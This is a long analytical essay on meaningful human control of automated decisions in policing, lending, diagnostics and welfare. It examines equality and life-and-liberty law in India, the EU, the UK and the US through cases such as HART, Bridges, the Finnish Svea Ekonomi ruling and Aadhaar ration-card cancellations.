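# Meaningful human control of AI decisions that affect rights to equality, life and liberty

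## What meaningful human control means, and the decisions it is meant to govern

Meaningful human control means that a person can understand, judge and change what an automated system does, and that others can hold that person answerable for it. The phrase began in arguments about weapons and is now used wherever a machine's output affects someone's basic rights, especially the rights to equality, life and liberty. Police forces use statistical models to decide where to patrol and whom to detain, lenders use them to decide who may borrow, and hospitals use them to read scans. Courts and legislatures in India, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States increasingly want a person, not only a machine, to control such decisions, but it is much less settled what that person must know and be able to do.

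### From a police record to a custody decision

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). The software used data about a suspect in custody, chiefly their past offences, to rate their risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. An officer saw the rating and decided whether to charge the suspect or offer them a place on Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme.

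People could intervene at every stage of this. Whoever chooses the records that go in could correct a false entry or leave out arrests that led to no further action. Someone also decides what the model predicts, which is usually a new arrest or charge rather than crime itself, because nobody observes all crime. Someone sets the line between "moderate" and "high". Lowering it puts more people who would have stayed out of trouble in the high group, while raising it leaves out more people who will reoffend. The officer can then question the suspect, read the file and depart from the rating, which is called an override. Later, a supervisor or a court can reopen the decision.

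Public debate tends to focus on the officer, who works with the results of all the earlier choices but can see few of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites HART as a warning because officers had the final say but often followed its rating. That claim rests on observers' accounts, not a count of overrides, so it is evidence that the tool influenced officers, but not of how much.

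### Three kinds of system

Any system that flags people makes two kinds of mistake: flagging someone it should not (a false positive) and failing to flag someone it should (a false negative).

Predictive policing is either place-based or person-based. Place-based systems divide a city into small cells and rank them by expected crime, using the dates, locations and types of past recorded offences. A commander receives a map and sends patrols to the highest-ranked cells. Person-based systems such as HART score individuals, and the score goes to a custody officer, a detective or, with the risk tools that some American courts use, a judge. A false positive on the map brings stops and searches to a street where nothing was about to happen, and because patrols record the offences they come across, the extra patrols can add to the data used for the next map. A false positive on a person can mean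 a night in a cell, or prosecution instead of rehabilitation. A false negative mostly harms other people, such as the victim of a suspect whom the police released.

A credit score expresses the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. Lenders, and the credit bureaus that collect repayment records for them, calculate it with a statistical model fitted to the files of past borrowers and records of who defaulted. Typical inputs are missed payments, current debts and the length of the credit history. If a new applicant's score falls below a cut-off that the lender has chosen, the lender's software refuses the application or passes it to an underwriter, the employee who judges loan risks. A false positive is a reliable borrower whom the lender turns away or charges more, and who may lose a home or a business as well as the loan. The lender seldom learns of the mistake, since a rejected applicant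 has no chance to repay. A false negative is a loan to someone who cannot afford it, which leads to debt, a damaged record and sometimes repossession.

Developers train much diagnostic AI on scans with known outcomes. Given a new scan, it estimates the probability of disease or marks a suspicious region. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in breast screening, in which the software flags likely abnormalities and a radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides on follow-up tests. Some systems send their output straight to the patient, such as Babylon Health's symptom checker, which was used alongside a British National Health Service practice and, according to the EDPS, failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A false positive leads to further tests, perhaps a biopsy, and weeks of fear, while a false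 negative delays treatment and can be fatal. Because both errors fall on the patient, she can sensibly accept a false alarm for the sake of her own safety. Choosing the threshold for flagging a case is different in policing, where a wrongly detained suspect bears the false alarm for the sake of other people's safety.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 the British government assured Parliament that weapons systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note from its Ministry of Defence had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British NGO that works to prevent harm from weapons, pointed out the mismatch. A promise of "human control" on its own rules out almost nothing, because a human always sets some parameters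 of a mission. The paper called for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements. The operator must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings, the reason the system proposed it and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

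A year later, in a memorandum for diplomats, Article 36 (2014) added an example that people still cite. Someone who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but has no control. The memorandum also described how weapons identify targets by indirect signs. A munition that searches for the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine may also find a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. Credit and crime models have the same weakness because they also rely on measurable signs of what they are meant to detect or predict.

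The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before it was clearly defined. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people were dropping the words "individual attacks", which left unclear whether they meant control over weapons, over their critical functions or over each use. Civilian discussions of human control have the same ambiguity. For example, a lender may control a scoring model and its cut-off without controlling the refusal of an individual applicant.

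States still disagree about whether to call the human control they want "meaningful". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, which follows the UN weapons talks, recorded broad support for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Austria and Belgium preferred "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the term. The expert group's final report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and these would supply most of the content of a requirement for human control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that in November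 the states agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### Tracking and tracing

Outside the weapons talks, philosophers asked what the phrase means. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says the purpose of such control is to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system has done. The most influential answer comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. It requires that the action come from a mechanism that responds to reasons, and that the mechanism be the person's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails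 the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so across a range of cases, including ones that did not arise. Their example is an image classifier that did well at telling wolves from huskies, but only by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

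*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The same person must meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, and commanders who accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one condition, so a gap in responsibility remains.

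Suppose a woman applies for a loan two years after a long stay in hospital, during which she missed four payments. She has since cleared the debt, but the lender's software scores her below the cut-off and she is refused. The relevant reasons are whether she is likely to repay and can afford the instalments, and the law adds that certain facts, such as her ethnicity, must not count against her. If her file shows only four missed payments, it is identical to the file of someone who simply stopped paying, and the two get the same score. If her score would have changed had she lived three streets away, the model may be relying on her postcode instead of the relevant reasons. One bad refusal gives the lender a reason to find out how often this happens and to whom, but it does not show that tracking has failed, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that deal in probabilities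 and ask only that they be reliable enough for their purpose.

Tracing requires a person who both understands the model and accepts responsibility for the decision. The analyst who built the model knows that it cannot distinguish illness from unwillingness to pay, but has never seen this application and considers lending decisions the branch's responsibility. The employee whose name is on the refusal letter would accept responsibility for the decision, but believes that the score has already taken everything into account. Understanding and responsibility were divided in the same way between the programmers and the commanders. The lender could close the gap by training the employee in the model's limitations and giving her the power to act on them, or by making one senior person answerable for using the model on applications like this one.

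Two features of the account limit how far it can protect rights. First, it does not require anyone to be present when a decision is made, because a system can track the reasons of designers or lawmakers. Second, a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad ends, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say. A bank that set out to exclude a minority, and built a model that reliably did so, would satisfy both of the account's conditions. Its managers would clearly be to blame, which has some value, but the applicants would still be denied loans.

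### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

Most laws and product descriptions use cruder terms that place the person relative to a "loop". Baum and Laux define these terms precisely by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. No decision would take effect with a human in the loop, whereas with a human on the loop, the decision goes ahead unless the person steps in. An underwriter who must sign every refusal is in the loop, while one who watches a queue of automatic refusals and can stop any of them before it goes out is on the loop, even if both use the same screen.

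In after-the-fact review, auditors sample last month's refusals and can then move the cut-off or have the model retrained. These changes help future applicants but not the woman who has already received her refusal letter. To help her, somebody has to reopen her case, and by then the house she wanted may have been sold to someone else.

None of these positions guarantees real control. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop, but Baum and Laux would not call that clerk an overseer, meaning someone who checks a system's outputs or operation. They think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it, which matters for the human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the loop metaphor should be dropped. They say it suits robotics, where signals run from sensors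 to a controller and back to the machine's moving parts, and a person can be part of that circuit. A loan decision, they argue, has no such return path, and "human in the loop" mostly serves to make a product sound safe. This is a fair criticism of marketing, but it applies less to the gate and the switch, which make sense without a loop.

### Too much trust and too little

Whatever the position, the person in it can rely on the machine too much or too little. Relying too much is called automation bias, and experimenters have found it even in experienced radiologists. According to the EDPS, operators may defer to a system because they feel unqualified to challenge one that handles complex data, or because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves right. The briefing argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect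 automated.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgment. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often predict at least as well as trained clinicians, yet many clinicians have continued to prefer their own intuition. Because people can also defer to machines too much, raw override rates are hard to interpret. A custody officer who accepts nineteen ratings out of twenty may be deferring blindly, or may know that the tool is good. To tell which, one has to know whether the officer was right to reject the one rating and accept the others.

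### What the person is for

Whether an arrangement for human control is adequate depends on its purpose, which people who call for such control often don't state. Davidovic (2023) criticises this omission in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identifies five common purposes, and argues that they lead to different institutional designs. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles for humans, including the "warm body" role. Three purposes matter most in arguments about rights: catching errors, giving the affected person a hearing, and assigning responsibility.

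To catch errors, an overseer needs time, skill and some source of information other than the AI's score. Withholding the score until she has formed a view may also help, as when a second radiologist reads a mammogram without seeing the software's marks. She does not need to meet the patient. Some errors do not show in any single file, and a statistician with a year's worth of decisions is best placed to catch those.

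A hearing needs almost the reverse. Someone has to listen to the suspect or the applicant, preferably before the decision takes effect, and must be free to change it in response. The woman with the hospital stay could explain her missed payments to such a person in two minutes. But that freedom also lets the listener act on prejudice or algorithm aversion, so a lender that offers hearings may make more mistakes overall. Anyone who values the hearing for the respect it shows will accept some extra mistakes, but anyone who wanted a human only for accuracy will not.

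Responsibility requires a named person with real authority over the system, who may never see an individual case. In Durham, the obvious person to hold responsible for where the line between "moderate" and "high" was set was a senior officer, not the duty officer in the custody suite. The duty officer could neither inspect nor adjust the rating, so blaming him for it would not give anyone control over the system. *Humans in the Loop* therefore urges lawmakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine, instead of carelessly placing a human in it.

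## What equality guarantees ask of whoever decides

Equality law concerns whom a decision treats worse, on what ground and for what reason. The main guarantees in India, the United States and the European Union don't specify whether a person or a machine must make that decision. The case for human control therefore depends on how much a human reviewer changes who is treated worse, on what ground or for what reason. The three legal systems also differ on what counts as unequal treatment, which is easiest to see by applying each to the same police risk score.

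### One risk score under three legal systems

Suppose a police force plans to prosecute suspects whom its software rates "high" and to offer the others rehabilitation. The software does not use ethnicity as an input. Before starting, the force tests the software on 2,000 past suspects whose later records it knows.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested within two years | 500 | 200 |
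| Rated high | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high and rearrested | 300 | 120 |
| Rated high and not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The police can truthfully say that a "high" rating means the same for everyone, because 60% of the high ratings in each group proved right. But minority suspects can correctly object that, among suspects who stayed out of trouble, they were four times as likely as majority suspects to be rated high.

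The difference in false positive rates follows from arithmetic, not a software bug. Let *p* be the share of a group that police rearrest, *s* the share of those people whom the software rates high, and *v* the share of high ratings that prove right. The false positive rate is then *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Here *s* and *v* are 0.6 in both groups, so the rates differ only because *p* does. As long as *p* differs and the score is imperfect, the force can equalise the false positive rates only by letting *s* or *v* differ between the groups. Because *p* measures rearrests, it also depends partly on where officers patrol.

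In India, Article 14 of the Constitution forbids the state to deny anyone equality before the law. Courts allow the state to sort people into classes if an intelligible distinction separates those inside the class from those outside it, and if that distinction has a rational link to the state's aim. The link exists here, since police rearrested 60% of the suspects with a high rating and only 35% of all suspects. Whether the distinction is intelligible depends on what the police can say about it, and "her score was above the cut-off" explains very little if nobody can say what produced the score.

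Since *E.P. Royappa v State of Tamil Nadu* (1974), the Supreme Court of India has also treated arbitrary state action as a breach of equality in itself, so a claimant need not find a better-treated person to compare herself with. Building on this, the advocate Sharma argues in *The Ghost in the Administrative Machine* that an opaque classification is inherently arbitrary because no court can test its logic, and that a statistically significant gap in false positive rates against marginalised communities makes a surveillance tool irrational under Article 14. These are proposals to the courts, and the argument from opacity is the better one, because the rating in the table is linked to rearrest equally strongly in both groups despite the gap. A claimant who relies on the gap would do better to plead indirect discrimination, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Lt Col Nitisha v Union of India*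 (2021), a case about women army officers.

The table would count for much less under American constitutional law, where an equal protection claim generally requires proof that officials acted with a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C. had failed a written test at about four times the rate of white applicants, and the US Supreme Court held that the disparity alone did not make the test unconstitutional. As *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) explains, courts fault the way the state acted, so an action that is unlawful on racial grounds may be lawful on other grounds, even if its effects are identical. The suspect would have a strong claim if ethnicity were an input to the score, or if she could show that the force had chosen postcodes in order to reach her community. Without such proof, a court would probably uphold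 the score, although Congress has gone beyond the constitutional rule in some statutes, notably on employment.

In the European Union, Article 20 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees equality before the law, and Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion and age. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. The equality directives cover employment and, for some grounds, goods and services, so they apply more readily to a lender than to a police force. A claim against the police would more likely rely on the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement, which prohibit certain discriminatory profiling.

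In Europe, discrimination can be unlawful even when it is unintended. A 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, cites the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Biao v. Denmark* for the rule that a measure with disproportionately harmful effects on a group is unlawful without an objective and reasonable justification. In a 2022 ruling on airline passenger screening, the EU's Court of Justice likewise held that a ban on discriminatory criteria covers indirect discrimination. Another 2023 Verfassungsblog post points out that seemingly innocuous data can stand in for a protected trait; an address, for example, can reveal religion or ethnic origin.

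So in Europe, given this table, the police would have to explain why public safety needs this cut-off and these inputs, and whether some alternative, such as ignoring arrests that led to no charge, would protect people nearly as well with a smaller gap. If they had no good answer, they would lose, even if nobody had meant any harm. An American force with the same table could win the constitutional case without giving any explanation.

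A custody officer could review the rating before the decision to prosecute. European judges would look at whom the police actually prosecute, so the officer would help the force only if her overrides narrowed the gap between groups. She would widen it if she gave majority suspects the benefit of the doubt more often than minority suspects. American judges would have one more person's motives to examine. In India, she could supply the missing reasons, but if she simply repeated the rating, by Sharma's reasoning she would have unlawfully surrendered her discretion to a formula.

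### Why the human check failed in *Bridges*

British law also requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, even before anyone has proved that discrimination occurred. This requirement is part of the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. The leading case on automated systems is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police had used cameras to scan the faces of passers-by and software to compare them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges complained that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, despite scientific evidence that facial recognition can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often. He did not allege that the software was in fact biased.

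The lower court had seen "an air of unreality" in this complaint. It gave weight to a "human failsafe", which required two people, at least one of them a police officer, to decide to act on an alert before it could lead to a stop. The Court of Appeal gave three reasons why this did not discharge the duty. The duty concerns how an authority informs itself, so a safeguard in individual decisions is irrelevant to it. People also make mistakes, especially in recognising strangers, which is why English judges warn juries about identification evidence. And the check did not address the complaint that the police had no information about possible bias in their software.

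A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts from deployments between 2017 and June 2018, of which 208 were false. The software was wrong in 66% of alerts about men and 82% of alerts about women. He attributed the difference partly to two watchlist faces so generic that they matched many people. He classed the people in 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias.

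The judges held that these were the wrong statistics. They give the share of alerts that were mistaken, whereas a test for bias must measure how often the software wrongly flags innocent passers-by from each group. That requires knowing how many people from each group walked past, and the system deleted their data almost at once to protect their privacy. (Similarly, in the table above, 40% of the high ratings in each group are mistaken, even though people who stayed out of trouble were four times as likely to be rated high in one group as in the other.) The court accepted that the police could not recover the deleted data, but said that the software might still have a built-in bias that needed testing.

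The police also could not rely on the manufacturer, which said that it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide mix of ethnicities, but kept the details confidential. The court accepted that the manufacturer had understandable commercial reasons for secrecy, but found that this did not help the police meet their legal duty, which they could not delegate.

The court in *Bridges* declined to decide whether the software was biased, and found only that the police had not done everything they reasonably could to fulfil the duty. People sometimes read more into the judgment, as Sharma does in describing it as insisting that the state prove its tools accurate and fair. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, frame the issue more accurately as who carries the burden of testing, the government or the person affected. *Bridges* puts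 that burden on the government. A force that ran a competent test and found a disparity would have taken the step that South Wales Police missed, though it might then face a claim for indirect discrimination.

A later case shows how little the failsafe may protect someone the software has misidentified. In February 2024 a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. In *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court ruled against Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo, who had challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy. The central issue was whether the policy left officers too much discretion. The claimants did not invoke the equality duty, so the *Bridges* ruling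 on investigating bias still stands.

### The Finnish loan refusal

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no record of missed payments, so an outside scoring service rated him by where he lived, his sex, his age and his mother tongue. It gave points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The company did not look into his income, and when he asked for reasons, it first told him that it did not have to give any.

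Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The tribunal backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company said it would appeal but never did. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, from the European network of equality bodies (Equinet), reports that the tribunal classed the practice as direct discrimination on several grounds. This case is easier than the police score because the protected traits were inputs, so nobody needed a table of outcomes to find them.

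The tribunal treated the four traits differently. According to Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, it banned any use of an applicant's sex and found the use of native language particularly reprehensible, but allowed that age might count, mainly for young applicants. The regulator also reminded banks that they may still use statistical methods to complement verified information about a customer's own finances, and that they are responsible for a score even if they buy it from someone else.

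The lender in this case lacked information about the individual applicant, so the case does not prove that equality requires a human decision. An employee who saw only the score would also have refused the man, while software that checked his income could have treated him lawfully. Such software is feasible in Finland. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) found that every lender it examined used the country's credit register and handled applicants' income data appropriately. It also found that some lenders had still not checked their scoring criteria against equality law, eight years after the tribunal's decision.

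### The argument for individual judgment

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Reuben Binns (2022) defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that more information is not enough to serve this ideal, and that only human judgment can meaningfully do so.

Individual justice is different from two ideas in computer science that are easily confused with it. Individual fairness means giving similar predictions to people with similar attributes. Group fairness means giving comparable results to different groups, for instance equal false positive rates. A model can satisfy either without achieving individual justice, as Binns noted in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), because neither requires anyone to consider the person as a unique case.

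The argument for having a person decide is roughly that a scoring model cannot distinguish a loan applicant who missed payments during a hospital stay from someone with the same record who just stopped paying. It therefore treats unlike cases alike, which is also a failure of equality. The lender could add a field for hospital stays, but another applicant may have missed payments while caring for a dying parent, and no list of fields will cover every good reason. So someone has to be able to recognise a relevant fact that nobody foresaw and act on it.

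The last step is the weakest. It was safe to assume that scoring formulas with fixed inputs would miss circumstances that no designer had listed, but language models can now read an applicant's letter and respond to such circumstances. Anyone who still insists on a human decision-maker must explain what a person adds besides noticing them. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) suggests empathy and accountability. A teacher who discovers that a failing pupil has been looking after siblings can show empathy by extending the deadlines, and a person can be liable for an unfair outcome, whereas software cannot. Both are good reasons for human involvement, but only empathy has much to do with equality, and only if the teacher shows it evenly to all pupils.

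Indian writers reach the same conclusion from the opacity of automated decisions. Tiwari (2025), in *Towards Rights-Based AI Framework In India*, imagines a public-sector bank's software rejecting a creditworthy rural applicant, perhaps because of her postcode or schooling. She has no way to understand or contest the result, and Tiwari calls for a right to human review. Sharma wants the state to give a plain-language reason for every automated decision that affects rights, to produce audits of its training data, and to name an officer who can override the system and must justify its decisions in court. If a claimant shows an unexplained denial or a pattern of exclusion, he wants courts to presume arbitrariness until the state proves otherwise.

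Most of this does not depend on a person making the decision. Sharma's example of an adequate reason is that tax databases showed an income mismatch, and a computer can print that on the notice. He also suggests that the state should prefer a simple decision tree to a neural network where either would work, and choosing the tree would remove much of the opacity without a reviewer. Only the named officer has to be human. Sharma derives that requirement mainly from the rule that officials may not hand over their discretion to a formula, which belongs more to administrative law than to equality.

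### The case for a fixed rule

A great deal of discrimination also happens through discretion. Two applicants with the same file and the same hospital stay may get different answers because one of them met an underwriter who liked his accent. A fixed rule at least gives both the same answer. Binns acknowledges that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that applying human judgment unevenly can itself create inequality. For example, if a lender reviews only the refusals that applicants contest, most reviews will go to confident and well-advised people. In an experiment on lending and hiring, the European Commission has examined whether reviewers remove bias or add their own.

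According to *The right to human decision*, governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of right to a human decision, but Huq thinks no general justification for it works. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into her case and found the mistake. Most people conclude that everyone should have such an official. Huq replies that every system makes some mistakes, including criminal trials, and that the proper question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed. In his view, adding human reviewers might well increase the total number of errors, and the money would do more good if spent on testing and repairing the software, because each correction would apply to everyone.

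Huq is also unconvinced by the objection that algorithms judge people by group statistics. If a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time, its absent owner can reasonably believe that it is blue now, but that belief would not change if the screen did, whereas the belief of a friend looking at it would. Huq grants that this difference matters when the state assigns responsibility for a past act, because a penalty that does not depend on what people did will not deter them. But he argues that statistical evidence is no worse in principle for predictions, and most government uses of machine learning are predictions.

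That distinction is harder to maintain in a police station than Huq's argument suggests. A custody tool like Durham's makes a prediction, but the officer uses it to decide whether to prosecute someone for an alleged past offence. The Finnish case raises a different problem, which is that treating like cases alike does little for equality until someone has decided which similarities may count. The score in that case was purely a prediction, and it gave the same points to anyone with the same four traits. It may even have been accurate on average. The tribunal still prohibited it, because equality law rules out some grounds of distinction whether or not they predict anything.

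Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. At a minimum, this means that the tool does not rely on flawed training data and meets the common standards of its industry. He admits that much work remains to define what equality would add. The police score, for example, is well calibrated in the statistical sense that a high rating is right equally often for both groups, yet it wrongly flags four times as large a proportion of one group as of the other. An industry standard could easily permit that. Huq argues convincingly that having a person review each case does not secure equality, but his argument does not establish what the people who run the system should do about the results in the table.

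### What equality requires directly, and where a reviewer helps

Before it hires any reviewers, an organisation that takes these guarantees seriously needs to complete that table with its own figures, which should cover final decisions as well as scores. Where privacy rules prevent this, as they did in South Wales, a controlled test with volunteers could provide some of the missing figures. Under *Bridges*, British public bodies have a legal duty to make this kind of inquiry. In the EU, an organisation without figures will struggle to justify a disparity once a claimant has shown one. American equal protection law gives organisations much less reason to collect figures, and officials who avoid finding out about disparities face less legal risk there than in Britain.

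The organisation also needs reasons that a claimant can test and a justification for any gap that remains. Indian law is potentially the most demanding about those reasons. Someone has to decide how many wrongly flagged people are acceptable for a given gain in public safety, and defend that decision. This is a kind of human control, but it is exercised by the people who choose the inputs and the cut-off, not by the custody officer.

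Legislators can also require a human reviewer. The EU's directive on airline passenger records requires officials to review every automated match individually by non-automated means, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes. The criteria that produce the matches must still be non-discriminatory, so the review is only an additional safeguard. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the human oversight duty in the EU's AI Act is also meant to counter discrimination, since its stated purpose includes protecting fundamental rights, though they concede that this may be a high expectation.

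Equality therefore supports using a human reviewer only if the reviewer treats groups equally, and somebody has to check that. A lender might appoint a reviewer so that people like the woman with the hospital stay get a fair hearing, and find after a year that the reviewer has reversed one refusal in ten for majority applicants and one in fifty for minority applicants. The reviewer's decisions would then also be a source of unequal treatment, and under European law the lender would have to justify them just as it has to justify the score.

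## What life and liberty guarantees ask of the procedure

Guarantees of life and liberty mostly regulate how the state locks someone up or withdraws a benefit, and seldom forbid it from doing so. They generally require the state to follow a rule fixed in advance, give reasons, hear the person affected, and submit to review by a court. Software can apply a rule and print a reason. But a hearing is pointless unless whoever conducts it can change the result, so the case for a human decision-maker is strongest at the hearing. Because these guarantees mainly bind the state, they matter much more to policing and public hospitals than to a private lender's refusal.

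### Article 21 and the cancelled ration card

In September 2017 an eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in the Simdega district of Jharkhand, in eastern India. The authorities had cancelled her family's ration card, which entitled them to subsidised grain, because it was not linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number tied to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. Her family said she had starved, while state officials blamed malaria. The grain stopped after a database changed the card's status, and Chaudhary (2026), in *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance*, writes that no official made a decision in the sense that administrative law assumes.

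Article 21 of India's Constitution forbids the state to deprive anyone of life or personal liberty "except according to procedure established by law". In its early years the Supreme Court read these words literally and accepted almost any procedure that a legislature had enacted. The court abandoned that reading in *Maneka Gandhi v Union of India* (1978). The government had impounded Maneka Gandhi's passport and refused to tell her why, claiming that withholding the reasons was in the public interest. The judges held that a procedure must also be fair, just and reasonable. They read a right to a hearing into the Passports Act, which did not mention one, but allowed the hearing to take place promptly after the decision if advance notice would give the holder time to leave the country.

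In *Olga Tellis* (1985) the court held that the right to life includes livelihood, so the same standard applies to a family that depends on subsidised grain. The reason for delaying Gandhi's hearing does not apply here, because the state loses little by warning a household before cancelling its ration card. Paying the arrears later does not undo the hunger the family has already suffered.

A fair procedure would have required only a letter telling the family that their card lacked an Aadhaar link, a few weeks to respond, and a clerk who could keep the card active while they sorted out the paperwork. The clerk would not have needed to understand machine learning, because the rule behind the cancellation can be stated in one sentence. The family's problem was that nobody with power over the card was listening to them, not the opacity that much writing about algorithms and rights focuses on.

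Aadhaar can also fail at the ration shop, where a machine checks the customer's fingerprint before the dealer hands over the grain. If the machine rejects a labourer's worn fingertips, she needs someone in the shop who is authorised to accept another proof of identity, because a letter and a hearing will not help her that morning.

In 2017, in the first of two relevant Supreme Court judgments called *K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*, nine judges unanimously recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of them, required any intrusion to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. A claimant can therefore challenge the design of a system as well as her own treatment, for instance by arguing that the state could prevent fraud without requiring a fingerprint to get food. Chaudhary also reads Chandrachud's opinion as including a right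 to know why the state has acted. The extension of that right to automated decisions is Chaudhary's own, since the judges were not considering automated refusals.

In the 2018 case, on Aadhaar itself, four of five judges upheld most of the scheme, including the use of biometric checks for welfare. They knew that the checks sometimes fail, but accepted the government's assurance that nobody would lose a benefit for that reason. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the Aadhaar Act. As Sharma reports, he thought it wrong for a person's dignity to depend on an algorithm. His dissent is not law, though campaigners for a right to a human decision often cite it. The assurance in the majority judgment helps the labourer more in practice, because she can hold the government to it.

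Litigation over exclusion continued in 2021, when the Supreme Court asked the central and state governments to answer a petition by Santoshi's mother, Koili Devi, about the cancellation of about 30 million ration cards. In *Pragya Prasun v Union of India* (2025), acid attack survivors complained that they could not pass a bank's online identity check because it required them to blink. The court held that Article 21 covers access to digital services. It ordered, among other things, a procedure by which a designated officer can override automated rejections of disabled applicants. This order is binding and comes close to a right to a human decision, but only for disabled people and only for digital identity checks.

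### Indian proposals and the draft rules for courts

Chaudhary wants to extend that right to every automated system that materially affects life, liberty, livelihood or dignity. A human would examine the case before the state withdrew an entitlement or imposed a penalty, and running the same model again would not count as an examination. The state would disclose the kinds of factors the system relied on, though not necessarily its code. The person affected could contest the outcome before it took effect, and independent auditors would regularly publish findings on high-stakes systems.

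Chaudhary's first demand, human review before any cancellation, would be expensive for a programme that cancels cards by the million, many of them duplicates or cards of people who have died. The state could spend less by sending every household a notice and giving a human review only to those that reply. But the households least likely to reply include people who cannot read the notice, and some of them need the grain most. Review before cancellation would protect them if the state employed enough reviewers to examine each case rather than just sign lists.

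Sharma proposes requiring a named officer to justify the system's decisions in court, without allowing the state to send the software vendor instead. He argues that judges could impose this now, without new legislation. He persuasively describes the present difficulty, which is that a judge who doubts an ordinary decision can call for the official's notes on the file, but a statistical model may leave no such notes. Naming an officer does not create that record, and an officer who cannot find out why any of 100,000 cancellations happened would be answerable for them without having control over them.

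Neither proposal is law. India has no dedicated AI statute, as the Hindi newspaper Jagran notes in a report on AI in the courts. India's data protection statute contains no right against automated decisions.

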